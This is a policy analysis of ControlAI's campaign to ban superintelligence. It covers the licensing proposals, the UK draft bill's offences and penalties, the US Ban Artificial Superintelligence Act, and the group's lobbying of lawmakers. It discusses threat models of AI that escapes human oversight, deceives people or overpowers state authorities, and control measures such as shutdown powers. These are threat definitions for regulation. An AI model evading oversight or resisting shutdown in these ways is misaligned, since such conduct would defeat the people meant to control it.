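Developers would also have to keep their systems bounded. They could not build or release a system without a safety case, which ControlAI describes as a robust argument that the AI will not use its dangerous capabilities. This requirement repeats the 2023 demand for proof of safety but no longer limits it to systems above a compute threshold.

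Finally, ControlAI proposed in the submission to prohibit superintelligence, meaning that AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". This threshold is lower than the one in the campaign's later legal drafts.

### Licences and the regulator

For AI development that does not cross the red lines, Phase 0 requires licences for large models and for the computers used to train them. ControlAI submitted these terms to the US government in March 2025, and the brief for other countries includes the same terms.

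| Licence | Who needs it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer planning to use more than 10^25 FLOP on one model | Present a detailed plan for managing risks, including how to shut the model down |
| Compute | A cloud provider or data centre operating above 10^17 FLOP per second | Track its hardware and check who its customers are |
| Application | A developer building a product on a licensed model | Declare the purpose and sector; approval is automatic if the product adds no significant capability |

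A data centre running at exactly the licensing threshold of 10^17 operations a second would need more than three years to reach the training threshold of 10^25 operations, so nobody could do a large training run in reasonable time on unlicensed machines. But the compute licence also covers clusters costing only a few million dollars, since about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10^17 operations a second at full speed.

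For the United States, ControlAI wanted Congress to turn the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Department of Commerce, into an independent regulator. The president would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them for staggered terms. Neither party could hold more than a bare majority of seats. Fees from AI companies would fund the regulator, as drug companies' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration. An AI Safety Board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of dangerous models. ControlAI advised against placing the regulator in the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would hinder its work.

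*A Narrow Path* would let national regulators stop a training run or a whole project, revoke licences permanently, have teams dismissed and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. The brief for lawmakers is a little milder. It proposes revoking licences, deleting AI systems and bringing criminal proceedings. The American submission, addressed to an administration that wanted to sustain the country's dominance in AI, includes the power to shut down models but not deletion or prosecution.

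### A training run under the scheme

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It rents a data centre that sustains 10^19 operations a second, so the run will take about 58 days.

The data centre is a hundred times over the threshold for a compute licence, so its operator must already hold one and must identify the customer before renting out the machines. The run is five times over the threshold for a training licence, so the company must apply before starting it and include its risk management plan and shutdown procedure. The regulator could reject a careless application, but a well-prepared company would probably get through, since competent people can write such a plan.

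The red lines are harder to satisfy. If the company says it wants the model to help design its successor, the regulator must refuse, whatever precautions the company offers. If the company drops that purpose and applies again, it still needs a safety case. A regulator that insists on a robust argument will reject the application, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a large general-purpose model is safe, as Miotti admitted in 2023. A more lenient regulator might accept good test results and close monitoring, and allow the run. The outcome depends much more on how strictly officials interpret "robust" than on any figure in the licensing table.

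If the model passes, another firm that wants to build on it, for example to make a program for hospital records, would apply for an application licence, stating its purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if the product was substantially similar to ones already licensed and did not make the model more capable.

The company could also avoid needing a training licence by shrinking the run to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, although the data centre would still need a licence and the red lines would still apply. The smaller run would have been illegal under the 2023 treaty. It would also be illegal under a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that also wants superintelligence stopped. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the start of the ban at 10^24 FLOP for training a model and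 10^23 for further training of a finished one. There could be exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Miotti's draft treaty, 2023 | ControlAI's licences, 2025 | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^20 | Below both thresholds | No training licence | Below both thresholds |
| 5 × 10^22 | Regulated | No training licence | Needs approval in advance |
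| 5 × 10^24 | Banned | No training licence | Banned |
| 5 × 10^25 | Banned | Training licence | Banned |

On compute alone, ControlAI's scheme is by far the most permissive of the three, but its red lines make it severe. A regulator who enforced them strictly could stop training runs of every size in the table.

### Phases 1 and 2

National restrictions could collapse under geopolitical rivalry or secret development, so Phase 1, which Miotti and colleagues call Stability, would create international institutions to uphold them. These institutions would be based on a treaty and together should form a lasting system of international oversight.

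One of the institutions is the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), a joint project to make AI safe. It is the successor to MAGIC, and one reader saw it as a version of the Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. The same reader suggested letting GUARD sell shares and access to its models to give the industry less reason to resist. Those sales would expose GUARD to the commercial pressure it is meant to avoid.

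As in the 2023 papers, individual countries would restrict AI at home before the joint project existed. Hausenloy and colleagues had imagined the United States and a few other countries adopting national moratoriums, which would then form the basis of a treaty and of MAGIC. Under either plan, the first countries to act would accept the disadvantages of restricting AI while others were still free to race ahead.

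Phase 2, Flourishing, would begin once the world was stable and would aim for "transformative AI under human control". Miotti and colleagues think this requires a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and engineering methods that make systems safe by design. Leahy also calls for such a science. With it, engineers might know what a system could do before training it, and regulators could have the sound basis they now lack for judging safety cases. Miotti and colleagues hope that humanity could then end disease and extreme poverty, have almost limitless energy and travel through space.

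In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti spent about 20 minutes on the science of intelligence, more than on any other topic. Yet it is the least certain part of the plan, because governments can pass a law by a given date but nobody can promise a scientific discovery within 20 years. Leahy expects this one to occupy mathematicians for generations. If he is right, Phase 0 would have to last far longer than planned.

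### Towards prohibition

Between 2023 and 2025, the campaigners raised their main compute threshold tenfold, from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, and replaced the ban above it with a licence requirement, although Miotti had expected thresholds to come down. They probably did so because developers had already far exceeded the old limit. By then, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would have meant withdrawing products that many millions of people used. Lawmakers also already knew the 10^25 figure, because the European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above it pose systemic risks.

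The outright ban, by contrast, became more prominent. In the 2023 treaty it was one paragraph in an agreement mainly about compute. *A Narrow Path* relied mainly on red lines, with licensing to support them, and by 2026 prohibiting superintelligence had become the campaign's central demand. A ban on a capability does not become obsolete when algorithms improve, and it is easier to explain to a lawmaker than a limit on the number of operations. But regulators have no way to measure superintelligence before a training run starts, as they can with compute.

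AGI has become less prominent in the campaign's proposals. In 2023 Miotti wanted it banned by name. In March 2025 ControlAI still told the American government that AGI would endanger all of humanity and might be only two to four years away. It compared building AGI to building the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, but the prohibition it recommended named only superintelligence.

The case for a treaty changed with the audience. The 2023 papers read like United Nations documents, proposing annual conferences in Geneva and a share in the benefits of safe AI for poorer countries. In a 2025 submission, ControlAI urged the Trump administration to make "the biggest deal in human history". Under the deal, Britain, France, China and others would accept American standards, impose equivalent rules on their own companies and pay their fair share of the cost. ControlAI said this would be a greater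 achievement than any effort against war or nuclear proliferation that had won the Nobel Peace Prize. This version included funding for research and security but no joint laboratory.

ControlAI backs up the flattery with the argument from self-interest that Leahy makes about a race with China. It argues that superintelligence would threaten the United States no matter who created it, even an American company, so the government has a reason to give up its own programme if everyone else gives up theirs in return. That reason is weaker if the government doubts that the others would keep their word.

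Miotti now puts the ban first and promises less about what would follow. In 2023 he and his co-authors envisioned a laboratory that would build AGI as soon as it could do so safely, and his 2024 plan still ended with transformative AI. By 2026 he would not say whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. The MAGIC proposal had offered countries a share of the profits, but he and his colleagues now conceded that countries would have to give something up by signing.

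## The bills to outlaw superintelligence

ControlAI published a complete draft law to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill with the same title as the draft in the House of Commons. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a ban in the US Congress on 23 September, but neither country has passed one.

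ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has 42 sections and is far more detailed than the campaign's earlier proposals. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* acknowledges that Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, supported the drafting. The draft relies on criminal law and gives the main powers to the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security. It contains no compute cap, licences or new regulator.

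### What counts as superintelligence

Section 3 defines an artificial superintelligence system as an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and police forces. An AI system is any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, which covers practically all machine learning.

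Under the bills, whether a system is illegal depends only on its capability. A system that could defeat the army would be illegal even if its developer had solved the alignment problem and it always obeyed its owner.

It is unclear how many of the authorities a system must be able to overcome. A court might require all four, or just one police force. The second reading could set a fairly low threshold, because criminals get round the police every day. An AI that could disable hospital networks while evading detectives would arguably do serious damage to national security. ControlAI presumably means something much more powerful, but nothing in section 3 requires the system to be more intelligent than a person.

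ControlAI has also backed a different definition of superintelligence. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes Sobel's proposed change to a separate cyber security bill. The change defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three, and few hacking tools could upend international stability.

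### The three kinds of precursor

The draft divides the precursors to superintelligence into resources, skills and accelerants.

| Precursor | What the Home Secretary must specify | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, meaning the capacity of hardware built to speed up AI | Suppliers keep records and report suspicious use |
| Skills | Cyberattack, manipulation of people, acquisition of money, development of high-risk technology | Developers must take precautions against improving them; improving them on purpose is a crime |
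| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Pursuing them is a crime |

Nothing is a precursor in law until the Home Secretary specifies it in regulations. The Home Secretary must specify everything in the table, but the draft sets no deadline. The act would come into force three months after royal assent, and if the regulations were not made by then, the ban on automated research would cover nothing until they were.

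The rules on compute are the mildest. The Home Secretary would designate suppliers, starting with those that provide a large share of the country's compute. They would record who their customers are, how much compute each gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of committing an offence. A company could still buy as much compute as it liked, whereas Miotti's draft treaty of 2023 would have capped it at a fixed number of operations.

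A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", meaning that people do little more than rubber-stamp its decisions or carry out its instructions. ControlAI defines manipulation as persuading people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, excluding speech and opinions that the European Convention on Human Rights protects. A chatbot that could talk users into injuring themselves might therefore have this skill, but one that changed their minds about taxes would not.

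The definition of high-risk technology is looser. It includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but also vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm", which describes an ordinary car. A court would probably insist on the "substantial risk" to the public that the definition also mentions, but an AI that could design a delivery van without help still comes close to fitting the wording.

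Automated AI research means using AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research "with material autonomy". The work could be choosing hypotheses, training and testing models, generating training data or designing chips. A system has material autonomy if it influences the aims or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage.

The UK draft improves on *A Narrow Path*, whose rule against AI improving AI could have applied to an engineer who asked a chatbot to repair a training script. The draft would allow this because the engineer set the task. It would prohibit a laboratory from leaving AI agents to choose and run its experiments over a weekend. But the laboratory might get around the ban by paying someone to click "approve" at every stage. ControlAI states that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement makes no difference for the precursor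 skills, but it did not repeat those words for automated research.

### How the offences fit together

Section 7 creates the main offence. A person commits it by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system or facilitate its development, or by engaging in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Section 9 makes it a crime to intentionally deploy or operate such a system.

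Facilitating includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill, so a company that deliberately made a model much better at hacking would commit the main offence even if it had never considered building superintelligence. The company could not cite the benefits it intended or its compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defence. The safety policies that Leahy dismisses as part of the race would therefore not protect AI companies against a charge of intentional development.

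To prove recklessness, the prosecution must show a substantial risk that the work could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. It must also show that the developer gave the risk too little thought, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. Under section 8, the court presumes that the risk was substantial if the work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. If the developer also neglected the precautions prescribed in regulations under section 13, and the neglect was connected with the risk, section 8 treats this as enough to prove the second element unless there is evidence to the contrary.

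Those precautions must include filtering the training data, making sure training does not reward the precursor skills, and managing related abilities that could carry over into them. A court must also consider any further precautions the developer took, but only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence, so it would ignore a better method of containing a superintelligence.

The presumption would probably apply to nearly every new frontier model. A model that becomes better at programming usually becomes better at breaking into computers, and developers seldom try to make a general-purpose model worse at persuading people or earning money. Anyone training such a model in Britain would therefore start with half the case for recklessness already made against them, and would depend on the regulations for protection. The Home Secretary must keep the burden of these regulations proportionate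 to the risk. Before making them, the minister must explain to Parliament which dangers they address and how, and must then review that explanation at least every six months. As with the safety cases in *A Narrow Path*, the outcome would depend on how strict the minister was.

Much also depends on the word "material". Under section 13, an improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's ability. That definition applies only to section 13, where the penalty is a fine. Sections 7 and 8 use the word without defining it, although a conviction under them can mean life in prison. A court would probably apply section 13's definition to those sections too.

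Section 14 separately bans anyone from intentionally engaging in an accelerant, such as automated AI research. Section 7 already treats accelerants as a way of facilitating superintelligence, so the two sections overlap almost completely. The ban has no exception for small models or safety research. Like the main offences, it also binds government departments.

### A model that finds security flaws

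Suppose a British firm trains a model to find security flaws in software so that its customers can repair them. The precursor skill in section 5 is the ability to "independently gain unauthorised access" to computer systems, and a model that can only read code and write reports does not have it. The firm would still have to comply with the section 13 precautions, because the ability to find flaws could obviously carry over into hacking.

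But a model that is good at finding flaws can often exploit them as well. If tests after training show that this one can now break into networks by itself, the firm is in a much worse legal position. Having an engineer always supervise the model would not help, because the legal test is what the model could do without supervision. The firm did not design the training to make the model better at breaking in, so it has probably not committed the intentional offence. It could still have been reckless, because the court would presume from the improvement that there was a substantial risk. The firm would probably be guilty if it had skipped the prescribed precautions. If it had followed them, the prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped.

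A second firm trains its model to break into networks, because customers pay it to attack their systems and report which attacks succeed. The customers have authorised these attacks, but a criminal hacker would need the same skill. The firm is deliberately improving a precursor skill, so it commits the intentional offence even though its purpose is defensive. The campaigners say they would keep specialised AI legal, but their draft would outlaw training this specialised model.

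### Penalties

An individual who commits one of the main offences can go to prison for life. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. ControlAI intends the same penalties for automated AI research.

A company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £2 billion, which is 10% of its turnover. It could also be fined up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about £2.7 million, for each day it carried on, which would add another £1 billion over a year. For companies with a turnover below £180 million, the maximum is a fixed £18 million instead of 10%. This is a larger share of a smaller company's turnover, so a start-up with a turnover of £50 million could lose 36% of it.

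A large developer might fear losing its models more than the fine. On conviction, the court must order the forfeiture of weights, training data, code, hardware and research records, including all copies, and then their destruction unless investigators need them as evidence. But the draft limits this to items used in or produced by developing or operating an ASI system. The firm that trained a hacking model could argue that its model was never part of such a system, and that it should keep the weights even if it had to pay the fine.

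Section 22 extends liability to individuals who are "wholly or partly responsible" for someone else's offence or who take part in it. An engineer or director has a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. This is a heavy burden to place on someone accused of a crime that carries a life sentence. The court would consider seniority and cooperation in sentencing.

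The lesser offences carry lighter penalties. Concealing information or defying an inspector can bring up to two years in prison. A developer that fails to take the prescribed precautions faces a fine, and the Home Secretary would set the amount later.

### Inspections and emergency orders

The Home Secretary could send inspectors into business premises to examine equipment and records and to operate the AI systems. ControlAI calls these visits "challenge inspections", a term from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors could forbid the company to watch their tests or keep the detailed results, which would make it harder for a developer to train its next model to pass. The draft does not require a warrant, though inspectors could not enter private homes.

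The Home Secretary can issue a suspension notice, which orders the recipient to stop an activity or stop using particular machines. To issue one, the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the recipient has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. A preservation notice forbids deleting evidence.

An emergency direction goes further, because the minister can give one to a company that has done nothing wrong. A precursor skill in one of the company's systems must be approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security, and the direction must be necessary to reduce that risk. The minister must consider whether something less restrictive would do. A direction lasts at most six months, and the minister can renew it only after giving Parliament reasons.

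The ordinary suspension notice has weaker limits than the emergency power. The Home Secretary can make it last for any period and does not have to report it to Parliament. The draft provides no appeal against either kind of order. A company could still ask the High Court to review the decision, but its computers would have to stand idle in the meantime.

### Other countries

The criminal law would apply only if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work took place in the United Kingdom. A laboratory could therefore commit an offence if its researchers designed a model in London and trained it in a Norwegian data centre, but not if it moved the whole project abroad.

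Section 32 addresses this gap by requiring the Home Secretary to seek a treaty that prohibits superintelligence worldwide and restricts its precursors. The treaty should include inspections, and measures to induce other countries to join. Britain would have to host or co-host a meeting of ministers twice a year. The government would also prepare plans in case a superintelligence appears at home or abroad, rehearse those plans every six months, and report to Parliament annually on its diplomacy. The draft does not mention a joint laboratory like MAGIC or GUARD.

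A government can comply with a duty to seek a treaty without obtaining one. Sobel acknowledged in an article for PoliticsHome that his bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, but he wrote that it would compel the government to reckon with the threat. He wanted ministers to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to press the matter.

### Mistakes in the draft

ControlAI's published draft contains several faulty cross-references. Section 20, which sets the fine for neglecting the prescribed precautions, refers to an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9). Section 13(7) requires the Home Secretary to review an assessment. Section 18, which sets the penalty for automated AI research, and section 25 both refer to section 14(1), but section 14 has no numbered subsections. Section 34 cites section 36 for the meaning of "reporting period", but the definition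 is in section 35(8).

The most consequential mistake is in Section 6, where the third and fifth subsections each refer to themselves. The cause seems to be a single numbering error, which made the sentence about specifying automated research paragraph (c) of the first subsection instead of a separate subsection. If it were separate, both references would be correct.

As drafted, the fifth subsection does not require a vote in both Houses of Parliament before the Home Secretary can add a new accelerant, though that is its purpose. Such additions would fall under the draft's default rule, by which regulations stand unless one House objects. Read literally, the draft would let the Home Secretary, without any vote, make a new line of research punishable by life imprisonment.

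The protection for whistleblowers also seems narrower than ControlAI intended. Section 24 gives them immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, which deals with enforcement, but the main offences are in Part 2. An engineer who worked on an illegal project and then reported it might therefore have no immunity for the work.

Parliament could quickly correct all of these mistakes. Courts can also correct obvious errors, though they are wary of doing so when it would create a criminal penalty. The mistakes would matter more if ministers adopted the text unchanged.

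### The bill that Sobel introduced

Sobel's bill, number 4288 in Parliament's system, is legally separate from the document on ControlAI's website, but press coverage has treated them as the same. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that ControlAI had drawn up the bill, and it quoted ControlAI's definition of superintelligence almost word for word.

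It is unclear whether Parliament ever printed a text of Sobel's bill. An MP can introduce a bill with little more than a title, and many such bills go no further. For example, UK Parliament's record of another private member's bill, *Assets of Community Value (Sports Facilities) Bill*, lists no papers. If Parliament never printed Sobel's bill, the Commons has only a title and a speech, and ControlAI's draft shows only what the sponsor wants. This makes little practical difference for now, because the government will not back the bill, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* on the day Sobel presented it.

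Lawyers seem to have published little about the wording. Laura Gallagher of Pinsent Masons, who specialises in technology disputes, said of AI liability in general that organisations could not escape responsibility by blaming the technology, and that those able to show proper oversight and testing would be better placed than those that treated AI as a black box. She was talking mainly about private law, under which someone who has suffered harm can sue. ControlAI's draft would punish a developer before anyone had been harmed, and careful oversight would do far less to protect a developer accused of the main offence.

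### The American act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the full text. They introduced the bill on 23 September as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate.

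The act defines superintelligence in two alternative ways. The first, as Sanders and Casar summarize it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any AI system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The second definition resembles ControlAI's test, but the first is much broader and would also ban AGI.

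The sponsors may have narrowed the first definition before introducing the bill. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, writes that the introduced text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. If this description is exact, a system that only matched human performance would no longer meet this definition. A court would still have to decide what counts as a domain and which humans to compare the system with.

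Besides the permanent ban, the act would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Opponents of regulation who refused to fund the department or confirm its leaders would therefore prolong the pause. After the pause, Stan reports, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

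The American act also covers precursors to superintelligence. Casar drew attention to its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. A strict ban could be severe, because chatbots can already deceive people. But Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer might therefore be able to keep a model after removing the forbidden ability.

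Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", or permanent dissolution.

| | ControlAI's UK draft | US act |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the authorities | AI that beats people at most tasks, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
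| Large training runs | No automatic pause | Paused at 10^25 operations or more, then allowed under charter |
| Enforcement | Home Secretary | New federal department |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Company penalty | Fine of up to 10% of turnover in most cases, and destruction of models | Dissolution |
| Other countries | Duty to seek a treaty | Policy of seeking agreements, backed by export controls |

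The American pause depends only on the size of a training run. ControlAI's draft would allow a very large run if the developer took adequate precautions, but could punish a developer for a small run that taught a model to hack.

The act has some support inside the AI industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, endorsed it, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But Republicans control Congress, and Cappelletti considered the act unlikely to pass. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a more measured approach was needed.

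### ControlAI's part in the American act

There is no public evidence that ControlAI wrote the American act. Neither the sponsors' announcement of 3 September nor the Associated Press report on the bill names the organisation. Pinsent Masons mentions the act right after reporting that ControlAI is working with legislators abroad on similar bans, but does not say that Sanders was one of them. Miotti has publicised the act as the first American bill of its kind, which shows that he welcomes it.

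The texts contain only weak evidence that ControlAI influenced the American act. Both the act and ControlAI's British draft use the word "precursor", and the act's threshold of 10^25 operations is the one ControlAI recommended to the US government in 2025 for training licences, though the European Union had used that figure earlier. Unlike the British draft, the act bases its definition on human cognitive performance and pauses all the largest training runs, so if ControlAI supplied a draft, the sponsors changed a great deal of it. ControlAI may well have briefed the sponsors or their staff, since it has an office in Washington and has met many members of Congress.

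## How ControlAI lobbies lawmakers

ControlAI's leaders started out in 2023 mostly by giving speeches and writing for the press, rather than by briefing politicians one at a time. Miotti has listed some of this work, including an address by Leahy to the House of Lords that September. Only members may speak in the Lords chamber, so Leahy presumably spoke at a meeting elsewhere in the building. A month later he took part in a Cambridge Union debate on whether AI was an existential threat.

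### The first campaigns

ControlAI's first campaign, in October and November 2023, sought to keep governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park from endorsing AI companies' scaling policies. Under these policies, a developer keeps training larger models and promises stronger safeguards as they become more dangerous.

ControlAI then turned to the European Union's AI Act, which was nearly finished. That November, France, Germany and Italy wanted to leave large general-purpose models to codes of conduct, and ControlAI campaigned against exempting them. In December the EU's negotiators agreed on binding duties for the developers of these models. ControlAI's campaign probably made little difference, because the group was about two months old and the European Parliament and many larger organisations had argued for the same result. Its next campaign, against deepfakes, ran until mid-2024.

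At Bletchley and in Brussels, ControlAI reacted to decisions that others had put on the agenda. Since the end of 2024, it has tried to set the agenda itself through the Direct Institutional Plan, which ControlAI's *Our Campaigns* calls the group's latest project.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out two steps, which it describes as simple and even obvious. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and its precursors. They then inform everyone who matters in a democracy, including lawmakers, officials and journalists, and try to convince each of them to take a position on those policies. ControlAI considers it a massive failure of civic engagement that nobody had seriously tried this before. It invites citizens and organisations in any country to follow the plan without waiting for ControlAI.

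In Britain about three full-time policy advisers do the work in Parliament. They began at the end of 2024 with no parliamentary contacts, lgonza reports, and they take each lawmaker through the same five stages:

1. An adviser contacts a lawmaker who has usually never heard of ControlAI.
2. If the lawmaker agrees to meet, the adviser explains the risk of extinction, online or in person.
3. The adviser asks the lawmaker to sign ControlAI's campaign statement.
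4. The lawmaker supports the campaign in public. ControlAI puts supporters' names and faces on its website.
5. The lawmaker acts in Parliament, for example by asking for a debate or proposing an amendment.

Alex Sobel has gone through the later stages more thoroughly than anyone else. He signed the statement, and in December 2025 he argued for regulation to his own party's supporters in a LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025). In 2026 he proposed an amendment and then a bill.

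ControlAI had been looking for someone to introduce that bill. It gave a full draft to the prime minister's office and told MPs on its *Campaign Statement* page that it would be honoured if one of them introduced the bill. ControlAI had also drafted a bill for the United States by the time it published the Direct Institutional Plan. Sanders and Casar could therefore have worked from a ControlAI text, though this does not show that they did.

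### What the signatories endorse

The British statement is four sentences long. Its signatories describe superintelligence as a threat to security and point out that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. They ask the government to deliver on "its promise" of binding regulation, but they do not ask it to ban anything.

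Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep it, while an opposition MP can sign to complain that the government hasn't. The signatories say that eminent people have said AI might cause extinction, but they do not quite make that claim themselves. lgonza describes them as recognising the risk, which is a natural reading but goes a little further than what they signed.

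The modest wording helps explain the wide support. The signatories, who do not all want the same thing from the campaign, include John McDonnell from the left of the Labour Party, Sir Desmond Swayne from the right of the Conservatives, two bishops, and Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign in Parliament by July 2026. She told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". She was worried that Britain was falling behind in developing AI. Her position is compatible with the statement, but someone who mainly wants Britain to build more AI could find ControlAI's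 draft bill hard to accept.

### Meetings and signatures

In a pilot lasting less than three months, ControlAI won over more than 20 parliamentarians, more than one in three of those it had briefed. It had more than 100 signatories by December 2025 and 125 by 5 May 2026. Of those 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords.

The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They cannot vote on the kind of ban ControlAI has drafted, because national security is a matter for Westminster. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after that count, so some of the 32 may have lost their seats.

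By then, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the cause signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings with different unconvinced lawmakers would have produced about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 signatories probably joined in other ways, such as by replying to an email.

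Nearly one in two is an impressive success rate for a stranger with an alarming message. However, the rate covers only lawmakers who agreed to meet, and they are probably more sympathetic than those who ignored the first email or declined. ControlAI should expect a lower rate if it eventually meets every member of both Houses.

Emails from the public have produced far fewer signatures than meetings with lawmakers. ControlAI gives people tools for writing to their representatives, and about a quarter of the 200,000 people on its mailing list are in Britain. The British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates directly produced between five and ten signatures. That is at most one signature per thousand emails, compared with about one for every two meetings.

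ControlAI also uses opinion polls to show lawmakers that voters agree with it. In January 2025 YouGov polled British adults for the group. TIME reported that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems were safe before release, and that 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. That is a broader ban than the one ControlAI later drafted, because a system could be smarter than a human without being able to defeat the British state. The poll shows that a ban would not shock the public, but it is weak evidence of how people would vote if the ban made their software worse, since people can support safety in a survey without giving anything up.

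### Debates in the Lords and an amendment in the Commons

MPs discussed AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. One speaker praised medicines designed by AI, then described a large cyberattack that AI had carried out almost unaided (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Anthropic had disclosed the attack the month before.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who had signed the statement, asked a question about superintelligence in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026. In a speech recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer who had first raised the subject as a hereditary member in their 20s urged the government to acknowledge publicly that superintelligence threatened humanity with extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. These demands make up ControlAI's full programme and go well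 beyond the statement.

Peers debated the subject again on 29 January. lgonza credits ControlAI with spearheading both debates, but such debates don't oblige the government to change its policy.

An amendment is a more serious step, because MPs may have to vote on it. On 18 March a group of Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs proposed new clause 12, or NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel had drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, meaning a situation reasonably likely to cause one of the following:

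- large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious damage to national security
- severe, large-scale harm to human life

The minister would also have to report on what might cause such an emergency, and consider the development of superintelligence as one possibility. NC12 would give the government the power to shut down AI in Britain, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Although the power would be of some use if a model malfunctioned in a British data centre, it would do very little against a superintelligence running in the United States.

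lgonza calls this the first time that Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. "Considered" is too strong, because the Commons had not yet discussed the clause in early May, and any MP can propose an amendment. Still, Sobel could now show colleagues a specific legal text, and the national press covered it.

### Sobel's bill and the letter to Burnham

When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, a minister told them instead about a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By the end of that month, Andy Burnham had become prime minister and appointed an AI minister who would attend cabinet.

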